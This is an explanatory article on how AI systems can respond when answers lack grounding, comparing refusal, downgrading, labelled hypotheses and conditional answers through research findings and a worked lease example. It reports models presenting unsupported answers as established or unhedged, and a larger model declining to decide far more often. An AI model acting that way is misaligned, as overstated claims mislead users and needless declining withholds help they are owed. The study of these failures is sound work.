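# How AI systems can respond when an answer lacks grounding: refusal, downgrading, labelled hypotheses and conditional answers

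## What it means for an answer to lack grounding, and four ways to respond

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write answers by predicting which words are likely to come next. A model can therefore write a fluent answer even when its sources and knowledge don't contain the information needed, or when the question is unclear. For example, the documents it was given may leave out a date the user asks for, or the user may ask about "the Giants" without saying which team.

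The model can give a flat answer anyway, with no qualification or condition. It also has four more careful options. It can refuse to answer because the grounds are insufficient, which many researchers call abstention. It can downgrade, asserting less than the user asked for. It can offer a labelled hypothesis, a specific conjecture that it marks as untested and presents with its basis and a way to test it. Or it can give a conditional answer, which holds only under a stated assumption that the model does not assert.

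### Grounding and truth

Grounding is the evidence that supports a claim. It can be a source that the user supplied or the system retrieved, an observation, a calculation, or reliable knowledge in the model. Related research also uses the word for things other than evidence for a claim. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) discusses both the link between words and the things they refer to and how speakers establish common ground. *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021) applies the term to any linking of concepts to context.

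Whether a claim is grounded depends on the evidence it is compared with. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares claims with the passages a system has retrieved. If the passages entail a claim, it is supported; if they contradict it, it is refuted; if they do neither, it is ungrounded, even if it happens to be true. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of hallucination (the usual name for fabricated or unfounded output), uses the training data instead, and counts a correct statement as a hallucination if no training example supports it.

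A model can do well on one of these measures and poorly on the other. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested that year's leading models on staying within a given document and on answering from memory. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% on the document test and 30.6% on the memory test, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and 57.1%.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) defines precisely when a statement is grounded in a document. A statement *s* is attributable to a passage *P* if an ordinary hearer would affirm, at a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". In one example, a paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968. The claim that he was 25 when the album came out is attributable to the paragraph, even though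 it never states his age, because the hearer can do the subtraction.

The definition deliberately does not require *P* to be correct. If the paragraph had said Harrison was born in 1941, the claim that he was 27 would still have met the definition, but it would have been false. A well-grounded answer can be false in this way, which is why Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures.

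Conversely, an answer without grounding can be true, but mostly by luck, as Bronder (2026) showed with an experiment in *Why Didn't It Check?*. The model saw a small table of candidates with one relevant field missing. The instructions defined a missing value as unknown, and a single tool call would have revealed it. For each table, Bronder prepared two possible values, one that made the tempting answer right and one that made it wrong. Without that call, the model could not tell which applied. In 64 such cases, Qwen3-32B presented 21 answers as established without sufficient evidence, of which 11 were right and 10 were wrong.

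A grader who looked only at accuracy would count eleven successes, although the model had no better evidence for those answers than for its ten failures. The tasks were artificial, and the result is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is. In a separate run of 512 responses, a Gemma 4 model made the tool call every time.

Holding the question fixed and changing the evidence can also expose the same problem. *EviScope* (Deswal, 2026) does this for 40 questions by adding, removing, distracting from or contradicting the evidence. Gemini 3.5 Flash did well overall, but it still answered 5% of the cases with an inserted contradiction.

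Grounding is also a property of individual claims more than of whole answers, since a reply can have good evidence for its main claims but not for the explanations around them. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) uses an AI judge to label each factual claim, and its scoring separates the claims that make up the final answer from the surrounding explanations.

The last kind of grounding, and the most disputed, is the model's own knowledge. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that a language model's output is ungrounded by default. On their account, nothing in how a model generates text separates a true continuation from a false one, so its output is grounded only when the likely words happen to match the facts or when something outside the model, such as a document search, constrains it.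 This is a good reason not to treat fluency as evidence, but some of what a model recalls can still count as grounding, because researchers can measure how often its recall is right. On a memory test by Cheng and colleagues, which used questions chosen for their difficulty, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 29.0%. Even the higher score would be weak support for answering such a question without qualification.

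### Confidence, calibration, risk and coverage

Confidence is the probability a system assigns to a claim being true, and it can be expressed as a number or a word such as "probably". Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the claims are true. If a system is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the claims it puts at 70% are true.

Good calibration is not enough to make confidence scores useful. If a system gets 60% of its answers right and labels every answer "60% sure", it is perfectly calibrated, but the labels don't help its user tell right answers from wrong ones.

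Risk is the share of the claims a system makes that are wrong. Coverage is the share of questions it answers or, in long texts, the share of information it retains. Suppose a system receives 100 questions, answers 80 and gets 20 of those wrong. Its coverage is 80% and its risk is 20/80, or 25%. Its designers then raise the confidence threshold, the level below which the system may not give an unqualified answer. Now it answers 50 questions and gets 5 wrong, so coverage has fallen to 50% and risk to 10%. The drop in risk depends on how well the system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, coverage would still fall to 50%, but risk would stay at about 25%.

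Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured how coverage and risk change when a question is missing information it needs. They asked five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) 142 factual questions, each once in full and once without the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Coverage fell from 98.3% to 66.3%, because the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the incomplete questions. Risk still rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

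The requests for clarification also prevented few errors. Wrong answers fell from 38.5% of all prompts to 34.5%, while correct ones fell from 59.9% to 31.8%. The models' wording was little help in spotting the wrong answers, since three quarters of them contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2%), but the difference was far too small to separate wrong answers from correct ones.

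Risk counts all wrong answers equally, however confidently the system gave them. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) also takes confidence into account. It ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking has no separate place for a hypothesis or a conditional answer.

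### A lease with a missing date

In an invented example, a tenant gives an assistant the papers for her lease and asks for the last day on which she can give notice. The lease runs for five years and requires six months' notice before the term ends. The cover sheet gives only the year the term starts, 2024. The date 1 April 2024 appears in one informal email.

The deadline can be calculated from the start date. If the term began on 1 April 2024, it ends on 31 March 2029, and the deadline is six months earlier, on 30 September 2028. To decide whether a missing value matters, Bronder tries every possible value and checks whether the correct answer changes. It changes here, because a start on 1 January 2024 puts the deadline at 30 June 2028 and a start on 31 December 2024 puts it at 30 June 2029. If the tenant had asked only whether she would still be in time in 2027, every possible start date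 would have given the same answer, and the assistant could have said yes without qualification.

The email makes it tempting to answer her actual question with a flat "30 September 2028". *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports a similar effect in experiments that added unsupported premises to school arithmetic problems. Some premises supplied a number to calculate with, such as the price at which a character sells her goods, and others were useless for the calculation, such as the state where she was born. Models flagged the useless premises more often than the usable ones. The gap narrowed as the models grew, from 30 percentage points to 12 in the Gemma family and from 20 to 15 in the Qwen family, but it did not close at any size tested. The email in the lease example is better than those premises because it is at least some evidence, but like the usable ones, it supplies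 a value ready for the calculation, in this case a complete date.

The assistant could instead refuse, telling the tenant that it cannot name the deadline because the start date is missing. It could downgrade its answer and tell her that the deadline falls between 30 June 2028 and 30 June 2029. It could suggest 30 September 2028 as a labelled hypothesis, tell her that this date rests on one informal email, and advise her to check the signed lease. Or it could give a conditional answer, that notice is due by 30 September 2028 if the term began on 1 April 2024.

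| Response | What the speaker commits to | What the user receives | What would show the response wrong | What the user must do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The papers do not settle the start date | The name of the missing fact | A start date somewhere in the papers | Find the start date and ask again |
| Downgrading | The deadline lies between 30 June 2028 and 30 June 2029 | A range of one year | A deadline outside the range | Find the exact date, or act by the earliest one |
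| Labelled hypothesis | One email points to 30 September 2028, and nobody has checked it | A specific date to test, with its basis | For the date, a signed lease with another start; for the stated basis, an email that does not mention 1 April | Check the signed lease before relying on the date |
| Conditional answer | A start on 1 April 2024 means notice by 30 September 2028 | A worked result that depends on one fact | A start on 1 April 2024 with some other deadline | Find out whether the term began on 1 April |

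The range is useful because, if the lease allows early notice, a tenant who gives it by 30 June 2028 is in time whatever the start date. The refusal gives her nothing similar to act on, although the assistant had the same papers in both cases.

### Where the responses blur

Refusing because an answer lacks grounding is different from a safety refusal, which declines a request because the answer could do harm, even if the evidence for it is good. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that both kinds begin inside a model as a shared commitment to decline and take on their distinct features in the final layers.

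Some replies fit more than one category. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of questions that an image cannot answer, separately records whether a reply contains both refusal language and an attempt to answer. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) call such mixtures "partial abstention" in *Know Your Limits*, and their definition of abstention also includes expressions of uncertainty.

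The harder boundaries depend on what it means to assert something. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) compares a rule that speakers assert only what their evidence justifies with a rule that they assert only what they believe, and finds that language models probably expect speakers to follow the belief rule. Under that rule, an assistant that believed the email could assert 30 September 2028 outright. The four responses all follow the stricter evidence rule.

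An assistant can downgrade a claim by generalising it, as with the range of dates, or by hedging it. Hedging keeps the content of the claim and states lower confidence in it: "The deadline is probably 30 September 2028." A hedged claim is still an assertion. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) counts a hedged answer as a substantive answer, not a refusal, in its instructions for classifying replies. The assistant remains answerable for a hedged claim, and if most of its "probably" claims turn out false, it is badly calibrated. With a labelled hypothesis, the assistant asserts that the email points to a date, but not that the date is correct.

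A weak assertion and a conjecture can sound the same in practice. OpenAI lists "I think", "I believe" and "It might be" as wordings for a leading guess that could well be wrong. If a system tells the tenant "It might be 30 September 2028", the tenant cannot tell which of the two it means. The system can make clear that it is conjecturing by stating the basis for its guess and proposing a test. If hypotheses did not count as claims, a system could lower its measured risk by relabelling its guesses as hypotheses. Anyone who excludes hypotheses from risk should therefore exclude them from coverage too.

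A labelled hypothesis and a conditional answer can contain the same dates. In a hypothesis, the speaker proposes 1 April as a plausible start date, while in a conditional answer the speaker leaves the start date open. For example, "If the term began on 1 November 2024, notice is due by 30 April 2029" is a good conditional answer even though the papers contain no evidence of a November start, but it would be baseless to offer that date as a hypothesis.

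Listeners can still take a condition as a hint that it is true, because they will wonder why the assistant picked that date. The assistant can explain that the date comes from an email and that it takes no view on whether the email is right. A phrase that begins with "if" can also be a hedge. "If my sources are correct", another of OpenAI's suggested wordings, has the form of a condition, but a speaker who uses it is normally relying on those sources and only admitting some doubt.

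Models seldom mark their assumptions unless prompted to. Sadi and colleagues searched the 471 answers that their models attempted to the stripped questions, and found that only 27 (5.7%) stated an assumed subject or noted the missing context before answering.

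## Working out what is missing

Before choosing among the four responses, an assistant needs to work out why it can't ground an answer. If the tenant's papers omit the start date, somebody can look it up, but if she has two leases and asks when "the lease" ends, no search will show which one she means. The table lists six kinds of shortfall, with examples based on her case.

| Shortfall | Example | Response it favours | Why |
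|---|---|---|---|
| The source is silent | The papers give no start date | Look further; failing that, refuse and name the missing fact, or give the part that the papers settle | The fact exists, so finding it beats guessing |
| Sources conflict | The cover sheet gives 1 April and the lease itself 1 May | A conditional answer for each date | Picking one date silently would hide the disagreement |
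| The question has several readings | "When does my lease end?", from a tenant with two leases | A conditional answer for each lease, or a clarifying question | The assistant may know both end dates and still not know which one she wants |
| The question rests on a false premise | "Why did my landlord waive the notice period?", when the papers show that he didn't | A flat correction | The evidence settles the premise, and any explanation would endorse it |
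| The user's goal is unknown | "Should I give notice now?" | A conditional answer for each likely goal, or a clarifying question | The papers can't show whether she wants to leave |
| Nobody knows the answer | "What will rents here be in 2029?" | A labelled hypothesis, or a refusal if there is no basis for one | Further searching won't find the answer |

The best response can depend on exactly what is missing. When sources conflict, the assistant can still give a flat answer if one clearly outranks the other, as a signed lease outranks an informal email. It should correct a premise in the question only if the evidence contradicts it. If the question assumes a waiver that the documents never mention, the assistant can say only that it found no record of one. When a source supports only a less specific answer, such as the year but not the day, the assistant can downgrade its answer to that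 level of detail.

Sometimes the question is clear but the source is ambiguous. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models decline to answer when the supplied text can't settle the question. One of its questions is "Who was late?", asked about a sentence in which Anna told Beth that "she should remind her that she was late". The model should refuse and give ambiguity as the reason. The benchmark has a separate group of cases for contradictory text.

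### Unclear questions and missing information

A question is underdetermined when its wording doesn't settle what would count as a right answer. A model has an information gap when the question has a definite answer that the model can't identify. The two are easy to confuse because either can leave a model with several candidate answers.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) discusses the question "What sport does Mia play?" Suppose a source describes two Mias, one who plays basketball and one who plays volleyball, and users ask about each equally often. A model that answers "basketball" will be right half the time, so a stated confidence of 50% is well calibrated. Now suppose there is only one Mia, and the model can't recall which of the two sports she plays. Its confidence in "basketball" may again be 50%.

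"I'm about 50% sure it's basketball" is therefore accurate but unhelpful in both situations. With two Mias, the model already has both answers, and the user only needs to say which Mia she means. With one Mia, the user has nothing to clarify, and the model should search for the fact.

A model can also split its probability between answers when no information is missing. If a user asks it to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, it may put some probability on Royalists and some on Parliamentarians. Both answers are correct, so it can give either one without hedging.

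Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested whether existing confidence scores can handle these differences. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one without the information needed to answer it. They applied 16 scoring methods to five models. To rate a method, they discarded the answers it scored as least certain and tracked how the quality of the rest improved. A rating of 0 means the method did no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 means it matched an ideal ranking.

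All 16 methods did worse once the test mixed ambiguous questions with the single-answer ones. The score for the best method on single-answer questions fell from 0.644 to 0.427. The score for asking the model to state its own confidence fell from 0.611 to 0.422, and to 0.262 on the questions with several right answers. The researchers counted only a request for clarification as a correct response to an ambiguous question, so factual errors don't explain the whole fall. The results still show that a single score is a poor guide when a system receives all these kinds of question.

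A separate check for ambiguity helps. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that adding a classifier's prediction of ambiguity to the usual uncertainty scores improved error prediction across the models and datasets tested. Developers can also clarify the question and see whether the model's answers converge. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), clarification reduced a Llama 3 8B model's uncertainty by 37% on questions where the paper's method had attributed that uncertainty to ambiguity. Across the models tested, clarification helped least where the method had attributed the uncertainty to a knowledge gap.

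*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could often identify ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but rarely mentioned the ambiguity when asked to answer. Giving the models retrieved documents made their answers more accurate, but it also made the models less likely to ask for clarification, even when the question was ambiguous. A system that retrieves documents should therefore ask the model to check the question for ambiguity as a separate step before it answers.

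### Estimating whether the evidence is enough

Once the question is clear, the system has to judge whether its evidence is sufficient. In 2024, Joren and colleagues defined a context (the text supplied with a question) as sufficient if some plausible answer exists given the information in it. Incomplete, inconclusive and contradictory contexts are all insufficient. A system can apply this definition while in use because it doesn't need to know the correct answer. When Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, classified 115 test cases, it matched the human labels on 93% of them.

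The text about two Mias counts as sufficient under this definition because it answers the question for either person, so a sufficient context can still require a conditional answer. The label is also binary and does not depend on which model will answer. The leading models of 2024 answered correctly in 35–62% of the cases with insufficient context, so the label alone was a weak predictor of whether they would be right.

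*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, October 2026) introduces SuffiCE, a method that replaces the yes-or-no label with a probability. SuffiCE works with evidence states. An evidence state *x* is a question together with whatever part of the evidence the model can see. For each problem, the researchers construct several states, such as a patient's history alone, the history with an X-ray, and the history with an X-ray and a biopsy.

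The model answers ten times from each state *x*. The share of correct answers, p̂, estimates p∗(x), the probability that the model answers correctly from that state. A copy of the model then learns to predict this share before an answer is produced. The prompt gives the copy two options, A for answering now and S for seeking more information. If the copy's raw scores for the two letters are *a* and *s*, its confidence is *c* = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eˢ). Training minimises −p̂ log *c* − (1 − p̂) log(1 − *c*), which on average is lowest when *c* equals p∗(x).

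Li and colleagues require the confidence to be calibrated and to change with the evidence. Calibration alone would not be enough. If a model always fails without the biopsy and always succeeds with it, a confidence of 0.5 in both cases is calibrated but doesn't help a doctor decide whether to order the biopsy.

One of their cases concerns a newborn with Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder that a biopsy can confirm. The model was Qwen3.5-9B, which has open weights and about nine billion parameters.

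| Evidence shown | Correct answers out of ten | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and X-ray | 4 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Before training, the model was almost certain in every state. After training, its confidence rose only when it was given the biopsy, although it was still too high when the model had only the history. Across four models and three datasets, training cut the mean squared gap between confidence and success by 20–60%.

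The improvement only partly carried over to new kinds of case. After training on cases from medical licensing exams, Qwen3.5-9B ranked real emergency admissions better than the untrained model did, but its calibration was worse. A confidence threshold that suits one kind of case may therefore be wrong for another.

### Why the same evidence can suffice for one model and not another

p∗(x) belongs to a particular model as well as to the evidence. On the same exam-based test cases, the average success rate ran from 0.44 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.71 for Kimi K2.6, a model from another developer. A biopsy that finds no ganglion cells settles the diagnosis only for a model that knows what their absence means. The gap nearly vanished on the emergency admissions, where the models only had to choose among four diseases and all averaged between 0.81 and 0.83.

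A larger model does not always reach more correct answers from the same evidence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave several models identical evidence for 300 claims. A model with 9 billion parameters reached the right verdict on 186 claims, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family managed 156. The larger model declined to decide far more often, and it was no more accurate when it did decide. Li and colleagues told their models to answer every time, so the success rates they report don't reflect how often a model would otherwise decline. Developers estimating p∗(x) for a working system should therefore use the same instructions that the system will run with.

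### Likely to be right, or supported?

An objection to SuffiCE is that it measures how likely an answer is to be correct, and an answer can be correct without support. One of Li and colleagues' own examples shows the difference. The question asks when the Republicans took control of the US Senate, worded so that the model has to combine facts from three paragraphs. With no paragraphs, Qwen3.5-9B answered correctly once in ten attempts, and that answer had no support from any document. With all three, it answered correctly only twice in ten, even though the paragraphs are sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition because a careful reader could work out the answer from them.

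In the lease example, suppose a model always trusts the informal email and answers "30 September 2028". Then p∗(x) is 1 if the term began on 1 April, because the model is right every time, and 0 if it began on any other day, even though the papers are the same in both cases.

A trained predictor has only the papers to work from, so it can at best learn how often such answers prove right in similar cases. That frequency may be useful for assessing informal emails, but it doesn't justify the assistant telling the tenant that her lease gives the date.

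The score is still useful despite the objection, but for fewer purposes. When a system is deciding whether to answer or keep looking, the score should reflect its chance of being right, and reliable knowledge in the model also counts as grounding. On questions that needed three paragraphs, success also stayed near zero until the model had the last one, so the score did follow the decisive evidence there. But when an assistant tells a user what a document shows, its answer needs a separate check against the document. Joren and colleagues found that combining a sufficiency label with the model's confidence raised the share of given answers that were correct by up to 2–10%.

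SuffiCE also needs known correct answers for training, so it can't learn directly from questions that nobody can answer yet. Users can't tell from a low score which fact is missing.

### Checking a scientific claim condition by condition

A system can find the missing fact by splitting a claim into parts and checking each one. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, February 2026) describes such a system for scientific claims. A language model rewrites each claim as minimal conditions, usually two to four, about things such as the population studied, the treatment and the outcome. It marks a condition as critical if its failure alone would invalidate the conclusion.

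A second, smaller model compares each condition with every sentence of the evidence and estimates the probability that the sentence entails the condition and the probability that the sentence contradicts it. For each condition, the system keeps the highest probability of each kind. If the contradiction probability passes a fixed threshold, the system labels the condition contradicted. Otherwise, it labels the condition supported if the entailment probability passes its own threshold, and missing if it doesn't.

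The researchers tested the system on SciFact, a set of scientific claims with evidence, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical abstracts with the answers yes, no or maybe. If the evidence contradicts any critical condition, the verdict is "refutes" on SciFact and "no" on PubMedQA. Otherwise, the verdict is positive if the evidence supports every critical condition on SciFact, or at least one on PubMedQA. All remaining cases become "not enough information" on SciFact and "maybe" on PubMedQA.

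The system can also decline to give any of these verdicts. For each critical condition, it calculates the absolute difference between the entailment and contradiction values. It uses the largest difference as its confidence and declines if that is below a threshold.

When six language models wrote the conditions and every case was answered (full coverage), accuracy was about 40% on SciFact and between 35% and 56% on PubMedQA. Abdaljalil and colleagues report that declining to answer often halved risk, the share of given answers that were wrong, but the gains were much smaller at high coverage. On SciFact, risk fell from about 60% to about 50% when coverage dropped to 80%. On PubMedQA, risk was slightly higher at 80% coverage than at full coverage for all six models, rising from 44% to 46.3% for the most accurate one.

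Splitting the claims didn't improve accuracy either. Using GPT-5.2, the system scored 35% on PubMedQA with splitting and 55% without it, and 39.5% on SciFact in both cases. Abdaljalil and colleagues defend splitting mainly because it shows which part of a claim lacks support, which is a good reason to use it for diagnosis.

The SciFact results call for particular caution. When the researchers switched off the evidence check, the system defaulted to a noncommittal verdict for every claim and scored 100%. That is possible only if every claim in the test was labelled "not enough information". If so, the full system recognised missing evidence in about two out of five cases and wrongly reached a definite verdict in the rest.

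### Splitting the lease question

The claim that the tenant must give notice by 30 September 2028 rests on three conditions, all of them critical.

| Condition | Evidence in the papers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The term runs for five years | The lease states this | Supported |
| Notice is due six months before the term ends | The lease states this | Supported |
| The term began on 1 April 2024 | The cover sheet gives only the year; one informal email gives the date | Missing, unless the email counts |

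If the email doesn't count, the SciFact rule gives "not enough information", but the PubMedQA rule gives "yes", because two conditions have support and the papers contradict none. The stricter SciFact rule is right here, since the deadline depends on all three conditions.

The confidence score would also hide the gap. Suppose the differences for the three conditions are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05. The system takes the largest, so its confidence is 0.95 even though the start date is missing. Abdaljalil and colleagues also describe a version that takes the smallest, which would give 0.05 and reveal the gap.

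If the email does count, the checking model will probably mark the third condition as supported, because it compares sentences without assessing their reliability. The assistant can prevent this by making the condition stricter, for example "The signed lease gives 1 April 2024 as the start date."

If a second email gave 1 May, the entailment and contradiction values could both be high and the difference between them close to zero, as it is when the papers contain no date. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It matters to the tenant because she would have to find a date if the papers had none, but work out which email to believe if two conflicted.

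In her actual papers, the start date is the only gap. The assistant should look for the signed lease first. If it can't get the lease, the two supported conditions are still enough for it to give the range of deadlines or a conditional answer.

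## Rules on which responses the evidence permits

After an assistant has assessed what its evidence establishes, it still needs a rule for what it may say. Two proposals from early 2026 set out rules in advance. One makes the form of a statement depend on the strength of its evidence, and the other allows a definite verdict only when outsiders can check the grounds for it. OpenAI's published rules for its own models leave more to the model's judgement.

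### Matching a statement to its grounds

*Normative Admissibility Framework for Agent Speech Acts* (Romanchuk, 2026) addresses the problem that nobody can check most of an AI agent's statements for truth before acting on them. Often there is no known right answer to compare them with, and Romanchuk considers it circular to ask a second model to judge them. He proposes checking whether a statement's form fits the evidence behind it, which a program could do mechanically, with the same result every time.

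The proposal is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. Anyone can submit such a working paper to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Romanchuk submitted this one as an individual through the independent stream, a route for documents from outside the IETF's working groups. It is dated 6 January 2026 and was due to expire on 10 July 2026. No later version seems to have replaced it. The draft contains worked examples but no tests on a real system.

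Romanchuk sorts statements into four forms:

- An assertive statement makes a claim without conditions, typically a recommendation such as "Task X should be prioritized".
- A conditional statement makes a claim of that kind under a stated condition.
- A refusal admits that the agent can't determine the answer.
- A descriptive statement reports a fact without recommending anything, such as "Task X blocks Task Y".

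He also sorts the evidence by kind and strength. Factual evidence concerns the observable world, such as a database record. Contextual evidence concerns the user's goals, preferences and situation. Evidence of either kind is strong if the agent has observed or confirmed it, and weak if the agent has only hypothesised or inferred it. Each kind as a whole is as strong as its strongest item. These two strengths determine which forms the agent may use.

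| Evidence | Permitted forms |
|---|---|
| Strong factual, no contextual | Assertive, conditional, refusal |
| Strong factual, strong contextual | Assertive, conditional, refusal |
| Strong factual, weak contextual | Conditional, refusal |
| Weak factual, with or without contextual | Conditional, refusal |
| Contextual only | Refusal |
| None | Refusal |

An assistant often has strong factual evidence but weak contextual evidence. Suppose it knows the tenant's deadline but is only guessing that she wants to leave. It must not tell her "You should give notice now", but it may say "If you want to leave, give notice now." Romanchuk assumes that every statement relies on all the contextual evidence the assistant holds, so a guess about her plans also blocks recommendations that have nothing to do with them. He accepts that this will sometimes be too strict.

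Two further rules stop an agent from treating its evidence as stronger than it is. A weak claim stays weak after passing through a tool, so retrieving the email with a search function doesn't make the date in it more reliable. An agent also can't use its own hypotheses to support its assertions.

To reach a verdict, a program applies four rules, which Romanchuk calls axioms, in a fixed order and stops at the first one that applies:

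1. A refusal is acceptable, whatever the evidence (A6).
2. An assertive statement breaks the rules if the evidence doesn't permit that form (A5).
3. A conditional statement is conditionally acceptable if it declares its conditions (A7).
4. An assertive or conditional statement with no evidence at all is unsupported (A4).

The rule on refusals covers only whether an agent may refuse. Romanchuk notes that frequent or strategic refusals may still be undesirable, and leaves it to developers to limit them.

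### The lease under these rules

The table below applies the rules to possible replies to the tenant. The lease terms and the year on the cover sheet count as strong evidence, and the date in the email counts as weak. Each reply is judged by the weakest evidence it depends on.

| Reply | Form | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "You must give notice by 30 September 2028." | Assertive | Not permitted |
| "Notice is probably due by 30 September 2028." | Assertive, by default | Not permitted |
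| "The deadline falls between 30 June 2028 and 30 June 2029." | Assertive, by default | Permitted |
| "Notice is due by 30 September 2028 if the term began on 1 April 2024." | Conditional | Permitted under that condition |
| "I cannot determine the deadline without the start date." | Refusal | Permitted |
| "My untested guess, from one email, is 30 September 2028. The signed lease would settle it." | Assertive, by default | Not permitted |

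The assistant can regain the right to assert an answer by making its claim more general. The range of dates is a different claim from the exact date, and it needs only the lease terms and the year, which are strong evidence. Romanchuk doesn't discuss generalising, but it follows from his rules. Adding "probably" to the exact date doesn't have the same effect, because the claim and its evidence stay the same.

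Romanchuk's rules have no separate form for a labelled hypothesis. He uses "hypothesized" only as a status for weak evidence, so the rules treat an openly marked guess like a flat answer, although it commits the assistant to much less. The assistant could work around this by reporting that one email gives 1 April 2024 and adding a conditional answer for that date. The tenant would then have the same facts, but the assistant would not have suggested checking 1 April first. Romanchuk could fix this by adding a fifth form for conjectures.

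### Contradictions in the draft

The rules contradict each other when there is no evidence. Suppose the assistant has none of the tenant's papers and says, "Notice is due by 30 September 2028 if the term began on 1 April 2024." The table of permitted forms allows only a refusal here, but the axioms allow the statement because it is conditional and declares its condition, and the program stops before it reaches the rule on missing evidence. The same happens when the assistant has only contextual evidence. The program checks the table only for assertive statements, so the table's limits on conditional statements have no effect.

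The rule on missing evidence is also almost redundant. An assertive statement with no evidence has already failed under A5. The rule could apply to a conditional statement only if its conditions were undeclared, but Romanchuk defines conditional statements as ones that state their conditions. His algorithm also includes an earlier step that withholds a verdict when the evidence is incomplete. If that step covered cases with no evidence, the rule would never apply.

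The table gives the better result in this example. Without the papers, the assistant has no reason to think that the term lasts five years or that the notice period is six months. But it needs only a calendar to say, "If a five-year term began on 1 April 2024, it ends on 31 March 2029." A conditional answer needs evidence for the step from the condition to the result, and Romanchuk's rules include no separate check of that step.

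His formula for strength doesn't match his explanation of it either. In the text and examples, a database record that the agent has observed, with a confidence of 1.0, is strong evidence. Under the formula, an item is strong only if its status is "confirmed" and its confidence reaches a threshold, such as 0.7, so the same record is weak and the agent may not base an assertion on it. Two programmers could follow different parts of the draft and build systems that give different results, although consistent results are one of the draft's main aims. Changing the formula to accept either "observed" or "confirmed" as the status would fix this.

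A more serious problem arises when the strongest item sets the strength of all the factual evidence. If the assistant rates the tenant's papers together, the strong evidence of the five-year term makes all its factual evidence count as strong. The assistant may then state 30 September 2028 outright, even though its only evidence for the start date is the email. Abdaljalil and colleagues' confidence score has the same problem when it takes the largest value. The assistant can avoid this by using the weakest evidence that a claim depends on, as in the table of replies above.

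Romanchuk's algorithm also accepts a descriptive statement if the agent has any factual evidence, however weak. He lists "due date is" among the phrases that mark a description, so "The due date is 30 September 2028" would pass based on the email, while "You must give notice by 30 September 2028" would fail. He wrote the framework mainly for recommendations, and it offers little protection when users ask for facts.

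### Detecting the form from the wording

A program following the draft identifies a statement's form by matching set phrases, without interpreting the statement's meaning. It looks for refusals first ("cannot determine", "insufficient"), then for conditions about the user's goals ("if your goal is"), recommendations ("should", "must"), other conditions ("if", "unless") and descriptions. If it finds none of these phrases, it classifies the statement as assertive.

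The program checks only the main claim, which Romanchuk takes to be the first sentence or first paragraph. This makes sense when an agent gives a firm recommendation and adds a condition at the end, because a reader may act on the opening alone. But the choice between sentence and paragraph can change how the program classifies an answer. For example, it would classify "Notice is due by 30 September 2028. That holds only if the term began on 1 April" as assertive if it checked only the first sentence, but as conditional if it checked both.

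The order of the checks also causes errors. "If the term began on 1 April 2024, you must give notice by 30 September 2028" is a conditional answer, but the program classifies it as assertive because it checks for "must" before it checks for an ordinary "if". The same problem affects one of Romanchuk's own examples, "If revenue impact is critical, Task X should be prioritized". He labels it conditional, but "should" makes it assertive unless a developer counts the revenue clause as one of the user's goals.

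Answers mistaken for refusals are more dangerous because they skip every other check. "The evidence for any other date is insufficient, so give notice by 30 September 2028" would pass because it contains a refusal phrase, although it is an unconditional instruction. Romanchuk warns developers that the program may confuse assertive and conditional statements, but he doesn't mention this error.

He chose "assertive" as the default so that agents couldn't avoid the rules by being vague, and he suggests that other defaults may suit exploratory work. The default is reasonable for vague recommendations, but it also treats hedged claims, labelled hypotheses and even clarifying questions as assertions. For example, the program would treat "Do you have the signed lease?" as a claim that needs strong evidence, because the question contains none of the listed phrases.

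### Definite verdicts only with a certificate

*Upholding Epistemic Agency* (Jülich, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for high-stakes uses of AI, where outputs can affect people's health, liberty or legal status, or public debate. A system may assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate that others can inspect and challenge. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined".

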